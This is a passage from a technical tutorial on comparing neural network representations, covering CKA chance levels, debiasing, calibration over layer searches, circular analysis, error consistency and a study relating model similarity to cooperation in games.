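Language models require a further choice, because each layer produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers often use the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compared language models with brain scans of people thinking up alternative uses for objects. With the last token, the best-matching layer was most often about 15% to 25% of the way through the model. With the average, it was most often in the final 15%. The position of the best layer therefore depended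 on whether the researchers used the last token's vector or the average.

### What unrelated representations score

A CKA score means little unless the researcher knows what score unrelated representations would get. Suppose X and Y are independent n × d matrices whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Let K and L be their n × n matrices of inner products between rows. Centering makes almost no difference here, so the derivation omits it.

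A diagonal entry of K is the squared length of one row. It averages d, and its square averages d(d + 2). An off-diagonal entry averages zero, and its square averages d. Because X and Y are independent, the product of matching diagonal entries in K and L averages d², while the product of matching off-diagonal entries averages zero. Each matrix has n diagonal entries and n(n − 1) others, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{n\,d^2}{n\,d(d+2)+n(n-1)\,d}=\frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

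Many language models have layers about 4,096 neurons wide. With 1,000 prompts, two unrelated layers of that width would score 0.80. With 10,000 prompts they would score 0.29, and it would take about 78,000 prompts to bring the score below 0.05.

The score is so high because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Each input's vector therefore has a much larger inner product with itself than with any other, so the largest entries in both inner-product matrices are on the diagonal. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, these entries account for about 80% of each matrix's sum of squares, and they are nearly the same for any two such systems.

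Real activations are not independent Gaussian numbers, and their chance level is usually lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all the ways of shuffling one system's inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D_X=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,K)^2}{\|K\|_F^2}$$

Here K is the centered inner-product matrix of X, and tr K is the sum of its diagonal. $D_X$ is the effective dimension of X, which equals 100 if the activity spreads evenly over 100 directions. The random layers above have an effective dimension of about 800. If two trained layers of the same width each have an effective dimension of 100, their chance level on 1,000 prompts is 0.10. The effective dimension varies between layers and models, so no single correction works for all of them.

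Width still matters in practice. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared vision models from two families on the same 1,024 images. The score a pair had to exceed to beat chance rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the remedy is to remove it. For debiased CKA, the researcher sets the diagonal of each inner-product matrix to zero and replaces ordinary centering with a version that allows for the missing entries:

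$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{\sum_l K_{il}}{n-2}-\frac{\sum_k K_{kj}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}}{(n-1)(n-2)}\quad(i\neq j)$$

The score is the cosine between the two adjusted matrices, and ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues show that its average over shuffles is exactly zero at any width, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$ for $n$ inputs. For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.0014.

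Murphy and colleagues showed the difference using brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 images. They compared two image classifiers with the correctly paired scans, with scans shuffled so that each belonged to the wrong image, and with random numbers. Standard CKA was high for the random numbers, and only slightly higher for correct pairs than for shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls. For the correctly paired scans, it was small but positive in some brain areas, and it recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later ones. On magnetic recordings of brain activity, standard CKA was the same for correct and shuffled pairs, and debiased CKA showed no similarity.

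Standard CKA can also mislead researchers who compare brain areas of different sizes with the same network layer. In these scans, the primary visual cortex had an average of 997 voxels and the face area in the left hemisphere had 112. With 720 images, the formula implies that pure noise would score about twice as high in the larger area as in the smaller one.

### Calibrating the maximum

Debiasing gives a single pair of layers an average chance score of zero, but the largest of many chance scores is still above zero. Suppose unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 pairs (two 12-layer models) would average about 0.15, and the best of 1,024 about 0.165. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected excess grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This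 growth is slow, especially when neighboring layers are similar, but it gives deeper models higher maximum scores. Deeper models also tend to be wider and more capable, so the raw maximum can appear to rise with capability only because the models are larger.

Testing each pair separately doesn't solve the problem, since about 51 of 1,024 independent pairs would exceed their own 5% thresholds by chance. Gröger and colleagues instead calibrate the maximum itself:

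1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the largest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that row 17 of its matrix no longer belongs to the same prompt as row 17 of the first model's. Apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the largest again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times. The maxima form the null distribution.
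5. Pool the original maximum with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ at the 95th percentile. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of 201 values.

Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighboring layers. Separate shuffles would destroy it and make the search look wider than it was. The calibrated score is

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

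where T is the original maximum. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.94 if the threshold is 0.10, but 0.72 if the threshold is 0.82. The p-value is the share of the pooled values that are at least as large as T, so with 200 shuffles it can't fall below 1/201. The whole procedure is cheap for CKA, because shuffling only rearranges an inner-product matrix that the researcher has already computed. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the raw maximum rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128, and so did the maximum of separately calibrated scores. The calibrated maximum did not.

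The shuffle must preserve any structure that the inputs would have even if the two systems were unrelated. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared vision and language models with models of electrical brain recordings from six people watching a television series. Consecutive moments resemble each other in both the recordings and the video, which alone produces some similarity. An ordinary shuffle destroys this continuity and sets the chance level too low. The paper therefore slid one sequence along the other, moving the end around to the beginning, to break the correspondence while keeping each sequence in order. For one family of brain-recording models, neighbor overlap with a vision model rose with model size, but so did the overlap after sliding, and the difference between them did not consistently increase. Text prompts can have similar structure. If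 the engineer's set contains five paraphrases of each question, the shuffle should move each group of five as a unit.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, one of the best-known claims about representational similarity. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link they reported between similarity and performance is limited to nearest-neighbor overlap.

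Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 images with captions, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. They took the maximum similarity over layers for each pair and correlated it with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
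|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap (10 neighbors) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall geometry. Calibration hardly affects neighbor overlap because the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01 (10/1,023) for every pair of layers, whatever their width. The remaining 0.45 for linear CKA is a moderate correlation, so the paper's phrase "largely disappears" is a little strong. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbor overlap, so the weaker trend does not mean that the similarity itself was an illusion.

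In a September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. They used the same 204 pairs and the same calibration, and added a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. The share of links that two models' trees have in common also rose with capability, and it ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbor overlap did (correlation 0.968). The researchers then gave less credit for a shared neighbor or link when the distance between the two inputs differed across the models. As they made this requirement stricter, both measures fell at similar rates and the trend with capability weakened.

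The spanning tree may be less global than it sounds, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind.

They also dispute the result for CKA. The highest shuffled score tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the large pair now scores lower than the small pair, even if its best match is between layers with a low chance level. In real families of language models, the correlation between size and CKA with vision models changed as follows.

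| Language-model family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer at mid depth or at the end, using the same preprocessing as Huh and colleagues, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence is limited for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, which have only three sizes each. Using a threshold from the wrong layers can't fully explain the reversal in LLaMA-1, because the trend also reversed when each pair of layers was calibrated before taking the maximum.

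The two studies are hard to reconcile on debiased CKA. Its trend disappeared under calibration in the first study but changed by no more than 0.06 in any family in the second. One would expect the smaller change, since the chance level of debiased CKA is already zero. Part of the difference may arise because the first study pooled all its model pairs while the second looked within families.

Even at a fixed layer, the trend can depend on preprocessing. The original preprocessing clips extreme activations before scaling each vector to unit length. With this preprocessing, the BLOOMZ trend at mid depth was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. Without the clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

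### What beating chance leaves untested

A shuffle test compares the observed score with the scores of systems that have no relationship. Two language models can pass it easily because they process the same words and have usually trained on much of the same text. Passing doesn't show whether the relationship involves the features that determine behavior.

The shuffle test rules out little, as earlier examples show. The networks X = (a, b) and Y = (a, c) would pass easily, although their outputs agree only half the time. The two models that scored 0.97 because of a single prompt would also pass, since a shuffle has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of lining up that prompt in both. Shuffling also breaks any similarity that comes from the raw inputs, so the test can't separate it from similarity the models learned. Cui and colleagues' random networks would very probably pass, so the engineer still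 needs the baseline from untrained networks.

To connect similarity with behavior, the researcher has to measure behavior and test the association directly. Searching over layers then creates a more serious problem.

### Circular analysis

Suppose a researcher has 20 independent pairs of models and wants to know whether similarity predicts the share of failures each pair has in common. The researcher computes the correlation separately for each of 32 layers and reports the highest. If similarity and shared failures are unrelated and the layers are independent, the highest correlation will average about 0.46. That would pass the usual 5% test, which requires 0.44 for 20 pairs. Neighboring layers are not independent, which would reduce the inflation but not eliminate it.

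Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data to select what to test and then to test it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues published a general warning about it in 2009. That year, Vul and colleagues examined studies that correlated brain activity with personality and emotion, and found many correlations that were "puzzlingly high" given how unreliable both kinds of measurement are. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* recounts that many of the studies had averaged only those voxels whose activity already correlated with the personality measure, so the average was bound to correlate with it too.

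Such findings may disappear under a stricter analysis. *Personality reflection in the brain's intrinsic functional architecture remains elusive* reports an attempt to confirm an earlier study that had linked personality to patterns of connection in the resting brain. The new data also produced extensive significant results, but mostly in different parts of the brain and for different traits. After a shuffling-based correction for multiple testing, the results were consistent with no relation between personality and these patterns.

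Double dipping is rarely deliberate. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between preliminary plots and statistics for months, until they no longer know which came first. The same can easily happen to someone who looks at a 32 × 32 map of CKA scores next to a list of model failures.

Choosing the layer with the highest similarity is less risky than choosing the one that best predicts behavior, because it doesn't use the behavioral data. It can still create a false association between similarity and behavior if deeper models have higher maximum similarity and also, because they are more capable, fail on the same prompts.

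### Separating selection from testing

The most direct remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and report the result on another. For predictions about new pairs of models, the researcher should hold out whole models rather than individual pairs, because pairs such as A–B and A–C share a model. This leaves few pairs for the test. Ten models make 45 pairs, but holding out three models leaves 21 pairs for choosing the layer and only three pairs made up entirely of new models. The other 21 pairs each combine a held-out model with one used to choose the layer. If the prediction also concerns new prompts, the test should use new prompts too.

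Nested cross-validation makes better use of limited data. The researcher divides the models into, say, five groups, chooses a layer by cross-validation within four of them, and tests that layer on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each group has been the test group once, then reports the average of the five results. If the chosen layer varies greatly between repetitions, the data don't support a claim about any particular layer.

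The study of creative thinking scored each language model by its best layer, which gives an upper bound on the model's similarity to the brain, and found that larger models scored higher (correlation 0.55). The search over layers might have produced this correlation, since larger models tend to have more layers to choose from. To check, the researchers chose the layer by cross-validation. They found that the inflation from picking the best layer did not grow with the number of layers, and that the correlation with size remained. The choice of token vector is a more serious concern, because the correlation with size came from the last token, a correlation with creative performance came from the average over tokens, and each was weaker with the other method.

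### Correcting for every choice together

Layers are one part of the search. A researcher who tries 32 layers, 4 similarity measures and 4 sets of test inputs has run 32 × 4 × 4 = 512 analyses. If none reflects a real association, about 26 will still be significant at the 5% level. With 20 pairs of models, the largest of 512 independent correlations would average about 0.64 by chance. Trying both kinds of token vector doubles the count to 1,024, and searching all pairs of layers instead of matched ones multiplies that by 32.

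The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of analyses. With 512 analyses, each p-value must be below about 0.0001, which for 20 pairs requires a correlation of roughly 0.76. This is too strict for overlapping analyses like these, in which adjacent layers and related measures give similar results.

Shuffling can take the overlap into account. The researcher shuffles which model's behavior goes with which model's representations, recomputes all 512 correlations, and keeps the largest. After a few thousand repetitions, an observed correlation counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. This is the same idea as calibrating the maximum over layers, except that the shuffle breaks the link between similarity and behavior instead of between two models' inputs. The researcher shuffles whole models rather than individual pairs so that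 pairs sharing a model stay together. The correction works only if it includes every analysis the researcher tried, even unreported ones.

Reporting many versions of an analysis can also make a result more credible. Potter and colleagues used four variants of CKA, two ways of averaging over layers and four sets of prompts, which allows 32 versions of each similarity score. They report consistent trends across the CKA variants and both ways of averaging, so their result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of either. But the versions are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same models and games.

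The engineer's easiest protection is to write down one layer, one measure and one set of prompts before looking at the second model's failures. That analysis needs no correction for the search, and the engineer can still run the other 511 analyses to find ideas to test on new models.

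## Testing whether similarity tracks behavior across models

The engineer can also test what a 0.95 CKA score implies about behavior by collecting many pairs of models, measuring each pair's representational and behavioral similarity, and checking whether the two rise together. The result depends on which behavior the engineer measures, which models are in the pool, and whether the statistical analysis accounts for the fact that pairs sharing a model are not independent.

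### Measuring agreement in behavior

The difference in accuracy between two models is the easiest variable to obtain, since it takes only one number per model. But it doesn't show which prompts the models get wrong, so two models with 90% accuracy differ by zero even if they have no failures in common. The share of prompts on which both models give the same answer is more informative, but it is high for any two accurate models.

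Error consistency removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos and others introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted it to language models. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two models' accuracies, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ the share of prompts that both get right or both get wrong. If their failures were independent, this share would be

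$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Error consistency is the excess over this figure, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In the earlier example of two models that each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and error consistency depends on how many failures the models share.

| Shared failures | Both right or both wrong | Error consistency |
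|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 82% | 0 |
| 40 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 |

Error consistency only partly corrects for accuracy. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 60%, their error consistency can't exceed 0.29, even if the second model repeats every failure of the first. A similarity measure that only detected differences in accuracy would therefore still correlate with error consistency. The engineer can include the accuracy difference in the analysis and also report the share of the first model's failures that the second repeats, since the prediction is about those repeated failures.

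Goel and colleagues point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores the models' confidence. Their alternative replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own output probabilities. This measure is better for predicting whether the second model will make the same mistake, but error consistency is enough for predicting whether it will fail on the same prompts.

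Capability can also confound the comparison. Goel and colleagues found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. If representational similarity also rises with capability, then a pool of weak and strong models will show a correlation between similarity and shared mistakes, even if similarity doesn't predict shared mistakes among models of equal capability. Controlling for capability can make a large difference. When Goel and colleagues tested language models as judges, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlations for the nine judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

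### What the benchmarks found

Ding and colleagues were among the first to evaluate similarity measures against behavior. They tested whether each measure was sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, such as deleting important principal components from its representation. They also tested whether it was specific, meaning that it didn't react strongly to differences that leave function intact, such as a different random initialization. CKA and measures based on canonical correlation often did poorly, while the Procrustes distance did consistently well. Ding and colleagues suggest that CKA tracks accuracy on unfamiliar inputs poorly because it responds weakly to moderate differences between representations.

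Their hardest test compares copies of BERT, a language model, that were pretrained and fine-tuned with different random seeds, to check whether similarity tracks accuracy on unusual sentences involving antonyms or numbers. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) still reports weak results, with no rank correlation for CKA, Procrustes or a canonical correlation measure above 0.24 on antonyms or 0.12 on numbers.

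*ReSi* (Klabunde and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark that applies 24 measures to graph, language and vision networks in six tests. Two of the tests concern predictions. One correlates the similarity of two networks with the difference in their accuracy, and the other with the difference in their output probabilities. For each architecture and dataset, the researchers trained ten networks that differ only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. The table shows some of the rank correlations that Khandaita and Gerken list. Positive values mean that more similar networks behaved more alike. The two language models classified the sentiment of sentences, and the four vision networks classified photographs.

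| Network and behavior | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | Neighbor overlap | Linear regression | Best of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.38 | 0.35 |
| SmolLM2, accuracy | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| BERT, outputs | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM2, outputs | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ResNet18, accuracy | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
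| ResNet101, accuracy | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| VGG11, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| VGG19, accuracy | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Across the eight rows, CKA came first twice and six other measures came first once each. Some of these wins are probably luck. If 24 unrelated measures were tested on 45 independent pairs, the best correlation would average about 0.29 by chance, higher than the best result for three of the four vision networks.

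The choice of behavior mattered as much as the choice of measure. For the same BERT networks, CKA was unrelated to differences in accuracy (−0.06) but moderately related to differences in outputs (0.48). Networks that differ only in their random seed tend to have nearly the same accuracy, so there may be little real difference in accuracy for a measure to detect.

Khandaita and Gerken tried to improve on these results by combining several layers. They turn each layer's similarity matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk among the inputs, multiply the resulting matrices from several layers, and compare the products for two networks. One version reached 0.74 on SmolLM2's outputs, well above the best older measure. But none of their measures beat the older ones on BERT's outputs, and the multi-layer versions reached only 0.17 on ResNet18. Layers spread through the network worked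 best for the accuracy test and the deepest layers worked best for the output test, so some of the improvement may come from the search over layers. Khandaita and Gerken acknowledge that no measure, including theirs, performs well everywhere.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, found much stronger relationships. They applied eight similarity measures to 19 vision models on 20 datasets, including stylized images, silhouettes, faces and flowers. They correlated each measure with an average of several behavioral measures, such as error consistency and the similarity of the models' confusions between classes.

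| Measure | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 |

The engineer should expect lower correlations than these, partly because the study measured behavior using new linear readouts trained on each model's representations, usually from the penultimate layer. It therefore tested whether similar representations support similar linear decisions, not whether the models' own outputs agree.

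Second, the pool included untrained networks with random weights. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks by 3.7 standard deviations on average, and the behavioral measures also separated them well. This difference alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose a pool contains 15 trained and 4 untrained networks, and pairs of trained networks score three standard deviations above all other pairs on both similarity and behavior. Even if similarity and behavior are unrelated within each group of pairs, the overall correlation will be 0.68. Bo and colleagues say they focused on such coarse distinctions and did not fully explore finer ones, such as differences in initialization.

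*ReSi* tests those finer distinctions, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. A measure can reliably distinguish a trained network from a random one and still fail to identify which of ten good networks will make the same mistakes. If the engineer is choosing among capable models, the relevant correlations are those measured across capable models.

### Pairs that share a model

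Ten networks give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. If one network has an unusual representation and also happens to be unusually inaccurate, all nine of its pairs will have low similarity and large accuracy differences, so a single network will be counted as nine pieces of evidence.

An extreme case shows how serious this can be. Suppose each pair's similarity is the sum of two model-specific numbers, $u_i+u_j$, and its behavioral agreement is $v_i+v_j$. With both sets of numbers centered at zero, the sum of products over all pairs of n different models is

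$$\sum_{i<j}(u_i+u_j)(v_i+v_j)=(n-2)\sum_i u_iv_i$$

The variances have the same factor of n − 2, so the correlation across pairs equals the correlation between u and v across models. With 23 models, a correlation must reach 0.41 to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who treated the 253 pairs as independent would use a threshold of 0.12 and find a "significant" result more than half the time when u and v were unrelated. Real similarity scores also vary in ways specific to each pair, so the error is usually smaller, but it can still be large.

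Shuffling whole models, as in the correction for layer search, gives a valid test of whether similarity and behavior are related at all. But the result may be significant only because models from the same developer resemble each other in both representation and behavior. To test whether similarity helps predict behavior once a model's family is known, the researcher can shuffle models only within families. Even 23 models in eight small families allow about two million such shuffles.

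Resampling whole models gives a confidence interval for the correlation. The researcher draws 23 models with replacement, keeps all the pairs among them, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this a few thousand times. When a draw includes the same model twice, the researcher leaves out the pair that model forms with itself, since its similarity would always be perfect. To draw conclusions about new model families, the researcher should resample families instead. With only eight families, the interval will usually be wide and approximate.

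### New inputs and measurement noise

Resampling models shows how much the result might change with other models on the same prompts, but the engineer's future prompts will differ too. Neuroscientists have the same problem because they want conclusions that hold for new people and new stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) presents methods that resample people and stimuli together.

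Simply resampling models and prompts together exaggerates the uncertainty. The variation in the result has a part due to models, a part due to prompts, and a part due to noise and to particular combinations of models and prompts. Resampling only models captures the first part plus the last, and resampling only prompts captures the second plus the last. Resampling both captures the first two parts once but the last three times. The researcher can correct for this by running all three versions and combining their variances:

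$$\sigma^2=2\left(\sigma^2_{\text{models}}+\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}\right)-\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

A low correlation can also result from noisy measurements of behavior. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor could reach with the available data. In brain studies, researchers estimate it from how well people's dissimilarity matrices agree. They correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's to get a lower estimate, and with the average of all the matrices, including that person's, to get an upper estimate.

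The number of prompts largely determines the highest correlation a predictor can be expected to reach with measured error consistency. For pairs of models with 90% accuracy and an error consistency around 0.33, the standard error of each pair's estimate is about 0.06 with 1,000 prompts and 0.18 with 100. If the true values vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of 0.87 with the estimates from 1,000 prompts but only 0.48 with those from 100. An observed correlation of 0.45 would therefore be close to the maximum with 100 prompts but only about half the maximum with 1,000.

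The same reasoning applies to the accuracy tests in *ReSi*. With 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which may be as large as the real differences between random seeds. The low correlations may therefore reflect sampling noise rather than a failure of the similarity measures.

### A worked case: cooperation between language models

Potter and colleagues tested a relationship between similarity and behavior in recent interacting language models, at a reasonable scale. They used 23 open-weight models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These form 253 pairs of different models and 23 self-pairs, in which a model interacts with a copy of itself, for 276 in total.

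The pairs played four games that involve cooperation:

- In word guessing, one model picks a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the word from the hint and the first letter. There is one round for each letter of the alphabet.
- In the public good game, each player starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30% before the players split it equally. Contributing nothing is best for a selfish player, but both do better if both contribute.
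- In divide-a-dollar, both players state how much of a dollar they want, and get nothing if their demands exceed the total.
- In the Keynesian beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer it is to two thirds of the players' average.

The last three games had five rounds, and the players saw each other's choices and reasoning after each round. The pairs also did four creative tasks, in which both models brainstormed and each then wrote something based on the combined ideas.

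For their main analysis, Potter and colleagues averaged linear CKA over all pairs of layers, using 1,000 passages of general text. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression:

$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the outcome when models i and j play, and the slope β is the expected change in that outcome as CKA goes from 0 to 1. The random effects $u_i$ and $v_j$ represent each model's tendency to do well or badly regardless of partner. They account for pairs that share a model and keep a generally capable model from creating a false association between similarity and outcome.

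The table shows the slopes, the outcomes they imply for the least and most similar pairs in the study, and the slopes after controlling for the difference in the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Game | Slope (95% interval) | Outcome at CKA 0.106 | Outcome at CKA 0.92 | Slope with MMLU control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing, correct of 26 | 7.23 (5.45 to 9.01) | 9.0 | 14.8 | 6.96 |
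| Public good, dollars | 51.8 (30.8 to 72.7) | 154 | 197 | 48.8 |
| Divide-a-dollar, dollars | 0.44 (0.21 to 0.67) | 1.52 | 1.87 | 0.45 |
| Beauty contest, points of 500 | 18.7 (5.8 to 31.7) | 421 | 436 | 13.4 |

The effect on word guessing is large. Controlling for MMLU hardly changed the first three slopes, but the slope for the beauty contest was no longer significant (p = 0.064). That game has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose zero, so similarity can make less difference.

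In the creative tasks, more similar pairs tended to produce fewer distinct responses. The effect was strong for haiku, clear for vacation ideas, and absent for stories. For fictional biographies, it was significant before the MMLU control (p = 0.034) but not after (p = 0.22). Similarity had no consistent relation to quality.

Similar models might score well simply because they make similar choices. Potter and colleagues tested this by adding the difference between the players' choices to the regression. In the public good game and divide-a-dollar, similarity remained a strong predictor and the difference in choices was not significant. In the beauty contest, the reverse was true.

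Potter and colleagues also controlled for four design factors together: whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and differed in size. Similarity remained the strongest predictor. In a repeat of the experiment with less random outputs, going from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by 0.34 standard deviations, while going from the smallest to the largest difference in size lowered it by 0.21. This ranking depends on the extreme pairs, because the researchers rescaled every predictor to run from 0 to 1. Unmeasured factors, such as overlap in training data, could also explain the result. Potter and colleagues suggest that similarity may be useful because it reflects such hidden factors.

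### How much the study supports

The random effects account for the most obvious dependence between pairs, but they assume that a model's general tendency in the games is unrelated to its average similarity to other models. If models with unusual representations also play poorly, this can bias the slope. The bias may be small with more than 20 partners per model, and giving each model its own fixed effect would remove it. The equation also assumes the same slope for every model and has no term for families, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow for a claim about new families.

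The self-pairs are a further concern. They make up only 8% of the pairs, but the highest score, 0.92, is for phi-4 paired with itself. A model guessing a word chosen by its own copy shares all of that copy's preferences and habits, including many that CKA may not capture. The control for identical models partly addresses this. That factor had a significant effect on cooperation in the main experiment but not in the repeat (p = 0.52). Leaving out all 23 self-pairs would be a simpler check and would show how much of the similarity effect applies between different models.

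The lowest score, 0.106, is also odd because it came from two versions of Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and pairs from the same family generally scored higher than others. Potter and colleagues note that Gemma models have low similarity to most models, but don't explain why. Averaging over all layer pairs can't fully explain the low score, since this pair also ranked last when only matched layers were compared. A few prompts with very large activations could be responsible, and the engineer's earlier checks for such prompts would show whether they are. Four of the 23 models are Gemmas, and 86 of the 276 pairs include at least one, so the main regression should also be repeated without them.

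In word guessing, the evidence that similarity matters most in early layers is weaker than the difference in slopes makes it look. The slope was 10.5 for similarity in the first third of the layers, 4.5 for the middle third and 3.5 for the last, and Potter and colleagues conclude that a shared basic understanding of words may be central to cooperation. But the standard error was about three times as large for the early layers as for the late ones. Dividing each slope by its standard error gives 7.8, 7.9 and 7.6, so the statistical evidence is almost equally strong for all three. The slope and standard error are probably larger for early layers because similarity varies less between pairs there, which makes the one-unit difference that the slope describes much larger relative to the actual variation. In the other games, no third of the layers consistently had the strongest evidence.

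Potter and colleagues describe similarity as predicting cooperation, but they fitted and evaluated the relationship on the same models. They left the Llama family out of one analysis because a Llama model had helped to measure novelty, but they didn't test predictions on a held-out model or family. The slopes also don't show how much of the variation between pairs similarity explains, or how close that is to the noise ceiling.

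Among these 23 models, pairs with higher CKA cooperated better on average, even after controlling for each model's general ability and several design factors. Someone choosing partners from this pool could reasonably use similarity as one consideration. It is plausible that similarity would also help with a model from outside the eight families studied, but that needs a held-out test.

It doesn't help the engineer much with shared failures, because two models can guess each other's words well and still get different arithmetic problems wrong. The engineer would need a similar regression with error consistency as the outcome, fitted to pairs of different models about as capable as the two in question.

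## Checking that behavior depends on the measured geometry

A correlation between similarity and behavior across pairs of models may come from a common cause, such as overlapping training data. The correlation is more trustworthy if the models' outputs depend on the activity that the similarity score measured. A researcher can test this by altering that activity and checking whether the outputs change.

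In the earlier networks X = (a, b) and Y = (a, c), feature a has a hundred times the variance of b or c, but X outputs the sign of b and Y outputs the sign of c. A linear probe can read a perfectly from either network, yet setting a to zero on every input changes neither network's output. Information is decodable if a probe can extract it from a representation, and used if the system's own output depends on it. Feature a is decodable but not used. It is also the only feature the networks share, so their CKA score of 0.9999 comes entirely from activity that affects neither output.

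### Patterns that the brain reads out

Neuroscientists faced this problem when they began training classifiers on brain scans. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, compared correct and incorrect trials in an object categorization task. Activity patterns contained category information in both the retinotopic cortex, which maps the visual field point by point, and the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to objects. The pattern was stronger on correct trials only in the later region, so they concluded that the brain uses some of these patterns but not others to guide behavior.

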